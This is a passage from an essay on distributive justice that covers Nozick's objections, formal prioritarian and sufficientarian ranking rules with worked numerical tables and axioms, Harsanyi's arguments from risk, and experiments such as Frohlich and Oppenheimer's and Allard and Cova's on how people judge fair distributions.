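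Defenders of Rawls answer that his principle applies to a society's main institutions and not to the choices people make within them. We don't expect a surgeon to ask what justice requires every time she negotiates her salary. Cohen did not want the state to force people into their most productive jobs, so the equality he wanted depends on people choosing those jobs willingly. He could also allow higher pay for unusually hard or unpleasant work, since the extra pay only makes up for a burden, but he rejected it for someone who would be just as well off as everyone else without it. Whether enough people would work on those terms is a question of fact. Societies that assume too quickly that they would not may treat a shortage as unavoidable when it comes partly from what their most productive members demand.

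### Goods that already belong to someone

In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick objected that all these arguments begin by treating what a society has as a stock to be divided. If goods fell from heaven like manna, he thought, it might make sense to ask which pattern of distribution was best. But people make things from materials they have bought or been given, and those things have owners from the start. On his view, a distribution is just if people acquired their goods fairly or received them from others in voluntary exchanges, whatever pattern results.

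Nozick would therefore ask who owned Frankfurt's 40 units before discussing how to divide them. If one of the ten people had made the medicine and needed only five units, the other 35 would still belong to that person, who would do a terrible thing by keeping them but would not violate anyone's right to them. Cohen (1986) explains in *Self Ownership* that, on this view, if people own themselves and can also come to own unequal shares of the natural world, inequality can grow without limit and nobody may reduce it at the expense of private property.

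The weakest part of the position is its account of how people come to own natural resources. Nobody made the land or the minerals in it, so even if people own what they make, that doesn't explain why anyone owns these resources. Marx had already complained that the German programme treated labour as the source of all wealth when nature is a source too. He added that people who own only their labour power can work, and therefore live, only with the permission of those who own everything else.

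Cohen thought that self-ownership also explained why Marxists had depended so much on abundance. They too believed that people own their own powers, so they were reluctant to say that the talented owe others part of what they produce. If there were more than enough of everything, society could be equal without anybody having to give anything up. Once we stop expecting such abundance, anyone who wants equality has to argue that people's claims to what they produce are limited.

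Nozick held that a person may not take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, nor may he charge whatever he likes if his water hole happens to survive when all the others dry up. Hume allowed the authorities to open private granaries in times of need less urgent than a famine. Both therefore let severe need override ownership in some cases. Nozick's limit on ownership protects people only from being made worse off than they would have been if nobody had been allowed to own such things, which is a much lower standard than having enough.

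## Formal theory: what each view implies in numbers and axioms

Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off without saying how much, and sufficientarians disagree about how to compare distributions in which some people don't have enough. Economists and philosophers make these views more exact with formulas that rank any two distributions. They can then ask which general principles, or axioms, each formula obeys, and whether any other formula obeys the same ones.

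The formulas assume that a number can represent how well a person's whole life goes, and that we can compare these numbers, and the differences between them, across people. Nobody can measure well-being that precisely. But a rule that gives bad answers when we know everyone's well-being exactly is unlikely to work well when we have to estimate it.

### The scoring rules

Let w₁, w₂, …, wₙ be the well-being of n people, and let s be the threshold for having enough.

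| View | Rule | Better distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ | Higher sum |
| Prioritarianism | g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ) | Higher sum |
| Leximin | Compare the lowest levels; if they are equal, compare the second lowest, and so on | Higher level at the first difference |
| Sufficiency by headcount | Count the people with w ≥ s | More people |
| Sufficiency by shortfall | Add up s − w for everyone below s | Smaller sum |
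| Sufficiency by capped well-being | g(min(w₁, s)) + … + g(min(wₙ, s)); break ties by max(w₁, s) + … + max(wₙ, s) | Higher sum |

In the prioritarian rule, g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, which means that it always rises but does so more and more slowly. The square root is an example. A rise from 1 to 4 adds one to the score, because √1 = 1 and √4 = 2. A rise from 9 to 16 also adds one, although the benefit is 7 units rather than 3. Many other functions have this shape, so prioritarianism is a family of rules, unlike utilitarianism, which is a single rule.

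Leximin resembles the lexical version of Rawls's difference principle, but it compares the well-being of individuals, whereas Rawls compared groups by their primary goods. The capped rule is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal version of Crisp's view. It treats everyone above the threshold as if they were at it, so no gain above the threshold can make up for a loss below. Well-being above the threshold counts only when two distributions tie on this score, and the rule then adds it up as a utilitarian would.

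### Four distributions

The next table applies the rules to four distributions among four people. The threshold is 16 and g is the square root.

| Distribution | Sum | Sum of square roots | Number with enough | Shortfall | Capped score | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 25, 25, 49) | 100 | 1 + 5 + 5 + 7 = 18 | 3 | 15 | 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 | 48 |
| B (9, 16, 25, 49) | 99 | 3 + 4 + 5 + 7 = 19 | 3 | 7 | 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15 | 40 |
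| C (16, 16, 16, 25) | 73 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17 | 4 | 0 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 | 9 |
| D (12, 12, 12, 12) | 48 | 4 × 3.46 = 13.9 | 0 | 16 | 4 × 3.46 = 13.9 | 0 |

Utilitarians choose A. In moving from A to B, the first person gains 8 units and the second loses 9, so the total falls by 1. Prioritarians who use the square root choose B, because the first person's gain adds 2 to their score and the second person's loss subtracts only 1.

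Sufficientarians choose C on any of the three rules. Moving from B to C closes the first person's shortfall of 7 units and takes 33 from the two richest people, but neither falls below the threshold. Leximin also ranks C first, because C has the highest minimum, 16.

Only Parfit's pure egalitarians choose D, where everybody has less than the same person has in C. His moderate egalitarians prefer C to D.

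Which option prioritarians choose depends on the function g. If g(w) is w^0.95, which is almost a straight line, they choose A. If g(w) is −1/w, which gives far more weight to the worst off, they choose C. So a prioritarian and a sufficientarian can agree on C, though the prioritarian has no threshold.

The three sufficientarian rules all rank C first but order the rest differently. The headcount rule ranks A and B equally because it gives no weight to whether the poorest person is at 1 or at 9. The headcount and shortfall rules both rank D last. The capped rule ranks D above A because it treats one person at 1 as a worse problem than four people at 12.

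### Three axioms

Theorists look for axioms that separate the rules, since there is no end to the cases they could compare. They usually begin with rankings that depend only on well-being and satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which person has which level. Strong Pareto means that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The headcount rule fails strong Pareto, because under that rule raising the poorest person in A from 1 to 9 while changing nothing else is not an improvement.

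Under the Pigou-Dalton axiom, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the gap between them shrinks, no well-being is lost in the transfer and nobody else's level changes. For example, (7, 5, 25, 5) must be better than (10, 2, 25, 5), because the first person has given 3 units to the second. Utilitarians are indifferent between the two, since both total 42.

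The headcount rule can even rank a distribution as worse after a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani 2022) gives an example in which well-being runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is ½. One person is at 5/8, another is at 0, and everyone else is at 1. If the person at 5/8 gives ¼ to the person at 0, they end up at 3/8 and ¼. Neither then has enough, so the headcount rule ranks the result as worse.

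Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who has written much of the formal work on prioritarianism, defends the axiom by comparing people's claims. Suppose that Iris is at 10 and Juan at 2. Iris has a claim to keep 3 units and Juan has a claim to receive them, and the benefit is the same size for both. If people's levels affect the strength of their claims, Juan's claim is stronger. Utilitarians deny that levels have this effect. They can offer their own axiom, that when two people's interests conflict and nobody else is affected, the larger benefit should win. Among rankings based on well-being, only utilitarianism satisfies that axiom, so choosing between the two axioms is much the same as choosing between the two views.

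Separability says that when we compare two distributions, we can ignore anyone who has the same level in both. Egalitarian rules often violate it. One such rule, a generalized Gini ranking, multiplies the lowest of three people's levels by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1. The Encyclopedia applies this rule to a case where Able and Baker live near each other and Rick lives far away.

| Option | Able | Baker | Rick | Score |
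|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 50 | 100 | 70 | 3×50 + 2×70 + 100 = 390 |
| Help Able at Baker's expense | 54 | 90 | 70 | 3×54 + 2×70 + 90 = 392 |
| Leave things as they are | 50 | 100 | 10 | 3×10 + 2×50 + 100 = 230 |
| Help Able at Baker's expense | 54 | 90 | 10 | 3×10 + 2×54 + 90 = 228 |

Under the rule, we should help Able if Rick is at 70 but not if Rick is at 10, though nothing we do will affect Rick. Parfit similarly objected that if we should raise average well-being, research on the ancient Egyptians could bear on whether to have a child now. Temkin accepts this kind of consequence, as his asteroid case shows, so separability rules out his view from the start and isn't a neutral test of it.

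Continuity requires that if one distribution is better than another, it stays better when people's levels change by a small enough amount. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks (10, 100) above (10, 10), because the lowest levels are equal and the other person has more, but it ranks (9.99, 100) below (10, 10), and would do so however small the reduction from 10. The capped rule also violates continuity at its threshold. If the threshold is 16, it ranks (16, 100) above (16, 16) but (15.99, 100) below (16, 16).

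| Rule | Strong Pareto | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capped well-being | Yes | Not above the threshold | Yes | No |
| Headcount | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shortfall | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Prioritarianism is the only rule in the table that satisfies all the axioms. Adler sets out a proof that any ranking based on well-being that satisfies Pigou-Dalton, separability, continuity and the background conditions must be a sum of concave functions of well-being. Anyone who rejects prioritarianism must therefore reject at least one of the axioms. Utilitarians reject Pigou-Dalton, and egalitarians like Temkin reject separability. Crisp has to reject continuity and, above the threshold, Pigou-Dalton.

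Continuity is the least intuitive of the three. The best argument for it is that we can measure well-being only roughly, so a rule whose ranking flips over a hundredth of a unit will often flip because of measurement error. Objections to absolute priority don't by themselves support continuity, because a ranking can violate it without giving anybody absolute priority. For example, a ranking could compare sums of square roots and use another concave function only to break exact ties.

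Hun Chung appeals to continuity and to cases like Frankfurt's medicine to argue for a rival to sufficientarianism that he calls prospect utilitarianism. It adds up utilities but takes the shape of the utility function from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses around a reference point. Benefits then count most near the threshold, but the view's verdicts don't change abruptly there. Davies (2022), in *The Prospects for 'Prospect Utilitarianism'*, replies that Chung's objections to sufficientarianism are misplaced and that his alternative has its own problems.

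One way to defend sufficientarianism is to say that something besides well-being changes at the threshold, such as whether people can run their own lives. Two distributions could then be nearly equal in well-being and still differ greatly in what matters. In *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, Cato and Chung (2026) examine this kind of defence formally. The defence's weakness is that autonomy also comes in degrees, so if people have absolute priority until they have enough autonomy, the jump occurs on the scale of autonomy instead.

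### One ranking with two justifications

For every prioritarian rule, there is a measure of inequality that gives a pluralist egalitarian exactly the same ranking of distributions. This follows from the decomposition theorem, by which any ranking based on well-being that satisfies Pigou-Dalton and continuity can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality.

We can construct this measure for the square-root rule. B scores 19, an average of 4.75 per person, which is the square root of about 22.56. On this rule, B is therefore as good as a distribution in which all four people have about 22.56, for a total of 90.25. The actual total in B is 99, so an equal division would achieve the same score with 8.75 less. An egalitarian can call this difference the amount of inequality in B.

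| Distribution | Total well-being | Inequality | Total minus inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 19 | 81 |
| B | 99 | 8.75 | 90.25 |
| C | 73 | 0.75 | 72.25 |
| D | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The last column ranks the distributions B, A, C, D, as the sum of square roots does, but the egalitarian and the prioritarian still disagree about why. If everyone moved from C to D, both would say things had got worse. The egalitarian would add that the change was better in one respect, because inequality had fallen from 0.75 to 0, while the prioritarian would see nothing good in it. The levelling-down objection therefore applies to the egalitarian's reason for the ranking, not to the ranking itself, and we can't tell which reason someone accepts just by watching which distributions they choose.

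The theorem shows that a suitable measure of inequality exists, but not that an egalitarian has any reason to use it. The measure in the table works only because its effects cancel out, so that people whose levels stay the same never influence a ranking. Egalitarians who think comparisons with such people matter would choose a different measure, and their rankings would then differ from the prioritarian's.

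### Axioms for having enough

Until recently economists had paid little attention to sufficiency. Alcantud and colleagues looked for axioms that lead to the headcount rule. Two of their four axioms are familiar ones, separability and the requirement that a distribution is no worse if people have more. A third says that, for some level short of the maximum, it is better for everyone to be at that level than for one person to be below it, no matter which other level the rest all share.

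Their remaining axiom, absolute individual improvement, is the strangest. Suppose that (0.9, 0.3) is better than (0.5, 0.6). If the first person's level then rises to the maximum of 1 in the better distribution and changes to any level at all, say 0.95, in the worse one, the axiom requires (1, 0.3) to be at least as good as (0.95, 0.6). Utilitarians would reverse the ranking, because (1, 0.3) gives the first person only 0.05 more and the second person 0.3 less. The headcount rule never reverses its ranking after such a change. With a threshold of 0.8, it ranks (0.9, 0.3) above (0.5, 0.6) because one person reaches the threshold rather than none, and it ranks the new distributions equally because one person reaches it in each.

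Alcantud and colleagues prove that only the headcount rule satisfies all four axioms. They say that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable should reject the rule, and they don't present the proof as a defence of it. Many readers will reject the rule, since it is hard to see why one person's last small step to the top should matter so much to the other person's claim.

In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Chambers and Ye (2023) derive the headcount rule from an axiom they call sufficientarian judgment, which doesn't mention a threshold. Suppose everyone has the same, and then a change in what Alice has makes society worse. Under the axiom, no change in what Bob has can even partly make up for this. For instance, if (5, 5) is better than (0, 5), then (0, 7) can't be better than (0, 5).

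Together with separability and the condition that it doesn't matter who has which share, this axiom allows only two grades of life. Suppose there were three, good, middling and bad. If everyone starts at middling and Alice falls to bad, society becomes worse, so the axiom implies that nothing that happens to Bob can improve it. But separability implies that moving Bob from middling to good is an improvement whatever has happened to Alice. The contradiction disappears only if there are at most two grades, enough and not enough, and then we can only count the people in each.

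The axiom looks more egalitarian than the headcount rule it produces. Chambers and Ye describe a weaker version, in which Bob's gain can partly, but never fully, make up for Alice's loss. For two people, this version leads to leximin instead.

Neither version requires that more be better, so the people who count as having "enough" could be those below a certain level of wealth. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, think the name "sufficientarian judgment" is misleading because the axiom allows a cap on wealth as well as a minimum. Chambers and Ye rule out a cap by adding the condition that having more never takes a person out of the group with enough.

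Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, think Frankfurt's headcount is a poor guide because it violates the Pareto principle and can recommend very unequal distributions when resources are short. They develop rules that work more like the capped one.

Their rules also cover choices that affect how many people will exist. For these choices the rules need a critical level, the well-being at which adding another person makes the world neither better nor worse. They show that this level can't be lower than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 16 and the critical level is 10. Then two people at (10, 10) are as good as one person at 10, and by strong Pareto (10, 12) is better than either. Absolute priority then implies that (10, 12, 16) is better than (10, 20, 20), since people at or above the threshold can't reverse a ranking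 based on the people below it. But strong Pareto implies the opposite, since two people are better off in (10, 20, 20) and nobody is worse off.

Bossert and colleagues point out that some of their rules avoid two familiar problems in population ethics. The repugnant conclusion is that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. The sadistic conclusion is that adding a few people with bad lives could be better than adding many with good ones. But their rules avoid both only if the threshold is set where life is just worth living, which is far below what most sufficientarians mean by enough.

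Basili and colleagues think the basic sufficientarian judgment is a grade, 1 for a person who has enough and 0 for one who doesn't, and that rankings come later. In their model, each person has a level of each of several capabilities, such as health and schooling. They show that a grading rule uses a threshold if and only if higher capabilities never lower anyone's grade, a person's grade doesn't depend on what others have, and the same standard applies to everybody. The threshold may consist of several combinations of levels, so either excellent health with modest schooling or fair health with good schooling might be enough.

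For cases where some people don't have enough, the paper also defines the distance from each person to the nearest sufficient combination, as the number of single-level steps between them. This measure wrongly counts extra levels as well as missing ones. Suppose enough means level 2 in both health and schooling. Someone with health 1 and schooling 2 is one step away, but if her schooling improves to 3, she is two steps away. This conflicts with the paper's claim that more capability never worsens a distribution's place in such rankings. Counting only the missing levels would solve the problem.

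Sufficientarians have mostly been vague about how to choose the threshold, and Basili and colleagues propose a vote. Each person submits a threshold, and a combination of capabilities counts as enough if it meets a majority of the proposals. With a single capability and an odd number of voters, the result is the median proposal. If five people propose 10, 12, 16, 18 and 30, the threshold is 16. The person who wants 30 can't raise it by asking for 100, and asking for less than 16 would lower it. Basili and colleagues prove that voters can't gain by misreporting with several capabilities either, provided that they always prefer thresholds closer to their own.

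People therefore have no reason to misreport the threshold they want when they vote, but they may want the wrong one. A taxpayer who sincerely prefers a low threshold because a high one would be expensive has as much influence as someone who has thought hard about what people need. Basili and colleagues also allow that a society might use thresholds only to judge whether it has succeeded, and decide whom to help first on utilitarian or egalitarian grounds. If sufficiency is only a target, much of the dispute between sufficientarians and their critics disappears.

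### Harsanyi's argument from risk

Utilitarians also have a formal argument, based on a theorem about choices with uncertain outcomes that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls it the seminal work on the subject. The theorem assumes that each individual, and a planner judging for society, ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that the planner follows the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that if two prospects are equally good for each person beforehand, they are equally good for society, and if one is better for everyone, it is better for society. Harsanyi showed that the planner must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If we treat people impartially, the weights are equal, and we have utilitarianism.

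To see why concern for distribution conflicts with these assumptions, suppose that a coin toss will decide how two people, Carlie and Dave, fare.

| Option | Heads | Tails | What each can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Carlie 80, Dave 20 | Carlie 20, Dave 80 | 50 |
| Safe option | Both 46 | Both 46 | 46 |

If we measure how good an option is for a person beforehand by their expected well-being, the gamble is better for both Carlie and Dave. But prioritarians who use the square root prefer the safe option however the coin falls, since √46 + √46 is about 13.6 and √80 + √20 is about 13.4. They must choose either the option that is worse for both people in expectation or a gamble that they know will turn out worse by their own measure. Egalitarians face the same dilemma, as does anyone else who accepts Pigou-Dalton.

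Most prioritarians apply their weights to the final outcomes and choose the safe option. This approach causes problems in Otsuka and Voorhoeve's case of Anandi, where only one person is at risk. Others apply the weights to each person's expected well-being. This ex ante version respects the Pareto principle and chooses the gamble, although it ranks every possible result of the gamble below the safe outcome.

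A third version finds, for each outcome, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. For the gamble, that level is 45 whichever way the coin falls, so this version chooses the safe option. It also lets Anandi take the bet that is best for her, because with only one person that level is her own. However, its verdicts can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect.

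The best reply to Harsanyi is to question the Pareto principle. Carlie and Dave both favour the gamble only because neither knows who will lose. We know that one of them will end up at 20 and will wish we had chosen otherwise. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has proposed keeping the principle only for risks in which everyone does well or badly together. In those cases, agreement doesn't rest on ignorance about who will gain at whose expense. Prioritarians can use Fleurbaey's rule without violating this restricted principle.

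Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's planner, by maximizing expected utility, ignores fair chances. The planner would be indifferent between drawing lots for Frankfurt's medicine and giving it to friends, because the expected sum is the same. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the unfairness of favouring friends is itself bad for the people left out and so belongs in the sum, but then the sum no longer measures only what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

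*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a planner comes close to satisfying Harsanyi's assumptions, which include the Pareto principle, the planner's ranking comes close to a weighted sum. Egalitarians and prioritarians who relax the Pareto principle must therefore violate it by a lot if they want distribution to count for a lot. In the example, the safe option lowers each person's expected amount from 50 units to 46.

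Risk is an even greater problem for sufficientarians who give absolute priority to people below the threshold. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues 2025) extends this kind of view to uncertain outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 16. One policy puts everybody at 17 for certain, and another puts everybody at 100, except for a one-in-a-million chance that one person ends up at 15. On this view, the first policy is better, because no gain above the threshold can offset even a tiny expected shortfall. Adler and colleagues treat this attention to improbable hardship as a distinctive feature of the approach. In practice, the view would rule out almost anything a government might do for people who have enough, since nearly every policy carries some small risk of harming somebody badly.

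They also show that such a view can't satisfy both expected utility and strong Pareto. If sufficientarians keep expected utility and continuity, they have to ignore benefits above the threshold, even to break ties.

### What the numbers mean

Harsanyi's second argument uses a veil of ignorance. We imagine choosing a distribution without knowing who we will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If we want the highest expected well-being, we choose the distribution with the highest average. The averages for A, B, C and D are 25, 24.75, 18.25 and 12, so we choose A and accept a one-in-four chance of having a well-being of 1.

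As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains, this method treats people equally before they know their positions but gives no protection against extreme inequality afterwards. Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but he thought that people behind it would choose the distribution whose worst position is best, which among these four is C. The philosopher Lara Buchak's view falls between these two. She argues that people behind the veil should be cautious and give extra weight to the worse possibilities, which leads to a generalized Gini ranking. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the bottom up, the scores are 178, 183, 169 and 120, so B ranks highest. Prioritarians can't simply adopt her argument, though, because rankings of this kind violate separability.

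Both of Harsanyi's arguments rely on Bernoulli's hypothesis, which holds that a prospect is as good for a person as their expected well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark are among its critics. Suppose instead that it is reasonable to be cautious, so that a sure 46 is better for Carlie than an even chance of 80 or 20. If the value of a prospect for Carlie or Dave is the expected square root of their well-being, the safe option is better for both. The prioritarian who uses the square root then satisfies the Pareto principle, and the utilitarian who adds up well-being violates it.

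This reply works perfectly only if the moral weights match the degree of caution that is reasonable for each person. It isn't obvious why they should match, since the weights concern how much more it matters to help the worse off, and caution concerns how much risk to take with one's own life. If they match because the weights follow from reasonable caution, priority for the worse off begins to look like prudence applied to society, which is what Otsuka and Voorhoeve object to.

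John Broome raises the deeper question of whether prioritarians and utilitarians really disagree. If we take the square roots themselves as our measure of well-being, A becomes (1, 5, 5, 7) and B becomes (3, 4, 5, 7). A utilitarian then compares totals of 18 and 19 and chooses B. Prioritarians answer that we shouldn't choose a measure of well-being to fit the ranking we want. The new measure treats rises from 1 to 4 and from 9 to 16 on the original scale as equal benefits, and we need an independent reason to believe that they are. This answer is convincing if we can compare benefits without relying on a moral ranking or on people's choices between gambles. Nagel's story about his children suggests that we can, at least roughly, because readers easily understand that the suburb would benefit the healthy child more than the city would benefit the other.

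*Egalitarianism Is False* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), an essay by a philosophy blogger, restates the utilitarian case by comparing a sure 50 units with an even chance of 101 units or nothing. By stipulation, an even chance of 100 units or nothing would be exactly as good for you as the sure 50, so the gamble is slightly better for you. Prioritarians care more about the first 50 units than the next 51, so they would choose the sure 50 on your behalf, against your interests.

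The stipulation defines the units by their role in gambles, so it leaves open whether the first 50 and the next 50 are equal benefits. If the right attitude to risk is to maximize the expected square root of well-being, 100 of these units represent four times as much well-being as 50. A prioritarian who values well-being by its square root could then agree that you should take the gamble. The objection therefore works against prioritarians who accept Bernoulli's hypothesis but not against those who reject it.

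In another of the essay's cases, you have lost your memory and think there is a 55 per cent chance that your life has gone well so far and a 45 per cent chance that it has gone badly. You can arrange to get a cake only if it went well, or only if it went badly. Bentham's Bulldog says that prioritarians must prefer the second arrangement despite the lower odds, since a cake matters more in a worse life. This holds only if the weight given to benefits falls steeply enough as lives get better to outweigh the difference in odds. Prioritarians who apply their view only to conflicts between people can choose the better odds.

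The essay also suggests why priority for the worse off seems right to so many people. Most goods have diminishing marginal utility, and we may wrongly assume that well-being follows the same pattern. This could well explain why some people prefer B to A, if they read the figures as incomes. It less plausibly explains why people want to help Nagel's second child, because few readers think of a painful handicap as a low income.

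## Experiments and surveys on what people judge fair

Rawls expected people behind a veil of ignorance to choose the arrangement in which the worst-off do best, while Harsanyi expected them to choose the one with the highest average. Both relied on reasoning alone. In the 1980s Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey tested the two predictions on groups of students in Canada and the United States.

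### Choosing a rule without knowing one's income

In the experiments reported in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992), students read about four principles and had to pass a test on them. They could choose the highest possible minimum income, which stood for Rawls's difference principle, or the highest average income. They could also choose the highest average with either a guaranteed floor or a limit on the range between richest and poorest. If they chose a floor or a limit, they had to name the amount.

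The students practised on problems like the one below. Each drew a slip that assigned them to one of the five income classes, and they received a dollar for every $10,000 of that class's income.

| Distribution (incomes in thousands of dollars) | Lowest class | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest class | Average, if the classes are equally large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 27 | 32 | 21.6 |
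| 2 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 31 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 18.2 |

If the classes are equally large, each principle leads to a different distribution. Maximizing the average leads to distribution 1, and maximizing the minimum leads to distribution 4. A floor of $14,000 leads to distribution 3, and a limit of $15,000 on the range leads to distribution 2.

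Each group then discussed the principles for an average of about 25 minutes and voted by secret ballot. If the members agreed unanimously on a principle, the experimenters paid them from a distribution that satisfied it, still assigning income classes by lot. If they didn't agree, the experimenters drew a distribution at random.

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, found that groups of students could reach agreement and overwhelmingly chose the highest average income with a floor. Both Rawls and Harsanyi had therefore wrongly predicted the students' choice. In a follow-up, the researchers lowered the minimum incomes in the practice problems, which should have made students worry more about ending up at the bottom, but the results still did not support Rawls.

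Across 145 students, Frohlich and colleagues found only one weak correlation (0.17) between willingness to take risks and support for any of the principles. Unexpectedly, the bolder students liked Rawls's principle slightly more. The students' own circumstances also had a small influence, despite the random draw. Those whose parents paid more of their college costs were a little less keen on the floor, and those who relied more on loans were a little keener.

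A later American experiment used similar principles with 94 groups of five. According to the online appendix to *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women’s Distinctive Voice?*, participants favoured the floor before discussion too, giving it an average rank of 1.59 out of 4. Of the 470 participants, 11 per cent ranked the highest minimum first and 16 per cent ranked no redistribution first.

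### What a floor can mean

When a group guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the average, it seems to share the sufficientarian belief that people should have enough and that the division above that level doesn't matter. But someone who cares about both equality and efficiency might also settle for a floor as a compromise, as Allard and Cova (2020) point out in *Equality Beyond Needs-Satisfaction*.

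If every income in the table tripled, a sufficientarian who had set the floor at $14,000 because people need that much would leave it there. Every distribution would then satisfy it, so this person would choose distribution 1, which has the highest average. Someone who wanted a compromise would raise the floor to $42,000 and choose distribution 3 again. The experiment can't distinguish between these two people because its principles referred to dollar amounts, not needs.

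A floor also appeals to people who think only of themselves, because any student might draw the lowest class and a guaranteed minimum insures against that. Most groups did not choose the limit on the range, the principle that dealt directly with gaps. This is some evidence that the distance between top and bottom was not their main concern, but a floor also narrows that distance by raising the bottom.

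In the later American experiment, the groups set floors from zero to $50,000, averaging about $27,000. People who shared an idea of what counts as enough would presumably have agreed more closely.

### Needs and gaps varied separately

Allard and Cova designed three studies to separate concern about needs from concern about inequality. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question. Each respondent read about one imaginary democracy in which pay almost always reflects ability and effort, then said whether it would be fairest to raise, keep or lower the minimum wage of $1,000 a month. Raising it by $450 would take $150 from each better-paid worker, so average pay would stay the same.

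In some versions of the country, the state provided cheap housing, food, education and health care, so that $200 a month covered a person's basic needs. In others, basic needs cost $1,400 a month, more than the minimum wage. The researchers also varied how much the other workers earned. The table gives the share of respondents who would raise the minimum wage.

| Study and pay of the richest quarter | Basic needs met | Basic needs not met |
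|---|---|---|
| First study, $5,000 | 38% | 65% |
| First study, $7,500 | 35% | 51% |
| Second study, $5,000 | 43% | 59% |
| Second study, $25,000 | 56% | 76% |

In the first study, with 196 respondents, 58 per cent overall would raise the wage when it didn't cover basic needs, compared with 36 per cent when it did. Many respondents were aiming at the threshold. When people needed $1,400, 29 per cent chose a new wage of $1,450, the lowest option above that line, compared with 5 per cent when $200 was enough. Inequality had no detectable effect (p = 0.23), and slightly fewer people would raise the wage in the more unequal countries.

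But each respondent saw only one country and had nothing to compare its pay gap with, so $7,500 may not have seemed very different from $5,000. In the second study, with 221 respondents, Allard and Cova raised the pay of the richest quarter to $25,000, 25 times the minimum wage. This time, 66 per cent would raise the minimum wage in the more unequal countries and 52 per cent in the others (p = 0.02). The effect was stronger (p = 0.002) when the researchers included people who had made one mistake on the comprehension questions.

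People may have responded to the second-poorest quarter's income rather than to the gap. That quarter earned $10,000 in the country with the top pay of $25,000, compared with $2,000 in the more equal country. Losing $150 matters much less to someone on $10,000, so a utilitarian would also be readier to raise the minimum wage there.

The third study tested how people respond when even the worst off are prosperous. Some of the 176 respondents considered a country where the minimum wage was $3,000, although $200 still covered basic needs, and the top quarter earned $75,000. The others considered one where the minimum wage was $1,000 and the top quarter earned $25,000. In the richer country 39 per cent would raise the minimum wage, compared with 46 per cent in the poorer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The average increase was also about the same, $187 in the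 richer country and $202 in the poorer one.

About two in five people wanted to raise a wage that was 15 times what a person needs, whereas hardly anyone should have wanted to if Frankfurt is right about our reactions. The other three in five left the wage alone, even though some workers earned 25 times as much. They may have thought those workers deserved it, or they may have been reluctant to interfere. One respondent wrote, "if [a society] is working well, don't mess with it".

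Some of those who wanted a higher wage may still have been sufficientarians. Respondents gave an average rating of 4 out of 5 when asked whether people on the $3,000 wage led a decent life, so not everyone was convinced that these workers had enough. A sufficientarian such as Huseby, who thinks it is harder to be content when others are much richer, could also support a higher wage. Allard and Cova reply that most sufficientarians don't hold this view, and that it conflicts with Frankfurt's complaint that comparing ourselves with others distracts us from what we need.

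The studies also can't distinguish egalitarians from prioritarians. Allard and Cova deliberately treat them as one group, because both want to help the worst off however well off they are. A vote to raise the $3,000 wage counts against the negative thesis, but it doesn't show whether participants cared about the gap or about how well off the workers were.

### Two lines on a chart

Inoue, Shimizu and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective equilibrium in practice and model selection*, tried to compare prioritarianism with sufficientarianism by surveying 2,707 people in Japan. Each respondent saw a chart of two societies with two members each. Both societies had the same total income, but it was split unequally in one and equally in the other. Dashed lines at 2.5 and 4 million yen a year stood for Huseby's minimal and maximal thresholds. The lower line was roughly the income at which people qualify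 for public assistance, and the upper line was the national average. The chart had ten versions, with the incomes in different positions relative to the lines.

People generally preferred the equal society, for instance when one person in the unequal society was below the lower line and equal sharing would put both people above the upper line. But when everyone was above the upper line in both societies, more people preferred the unequal one.

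Neither theory predicts this result. Prioritarians should prefer equal shares in all ten versions, because the total is the same. Sufficientarians should be indifferent when everyone is above the upper line. The wording may explain part of the result, because respondents were asked which set of incomes they preferred, and someone can prefer a society with a chance of being rich without thinking it fairer.

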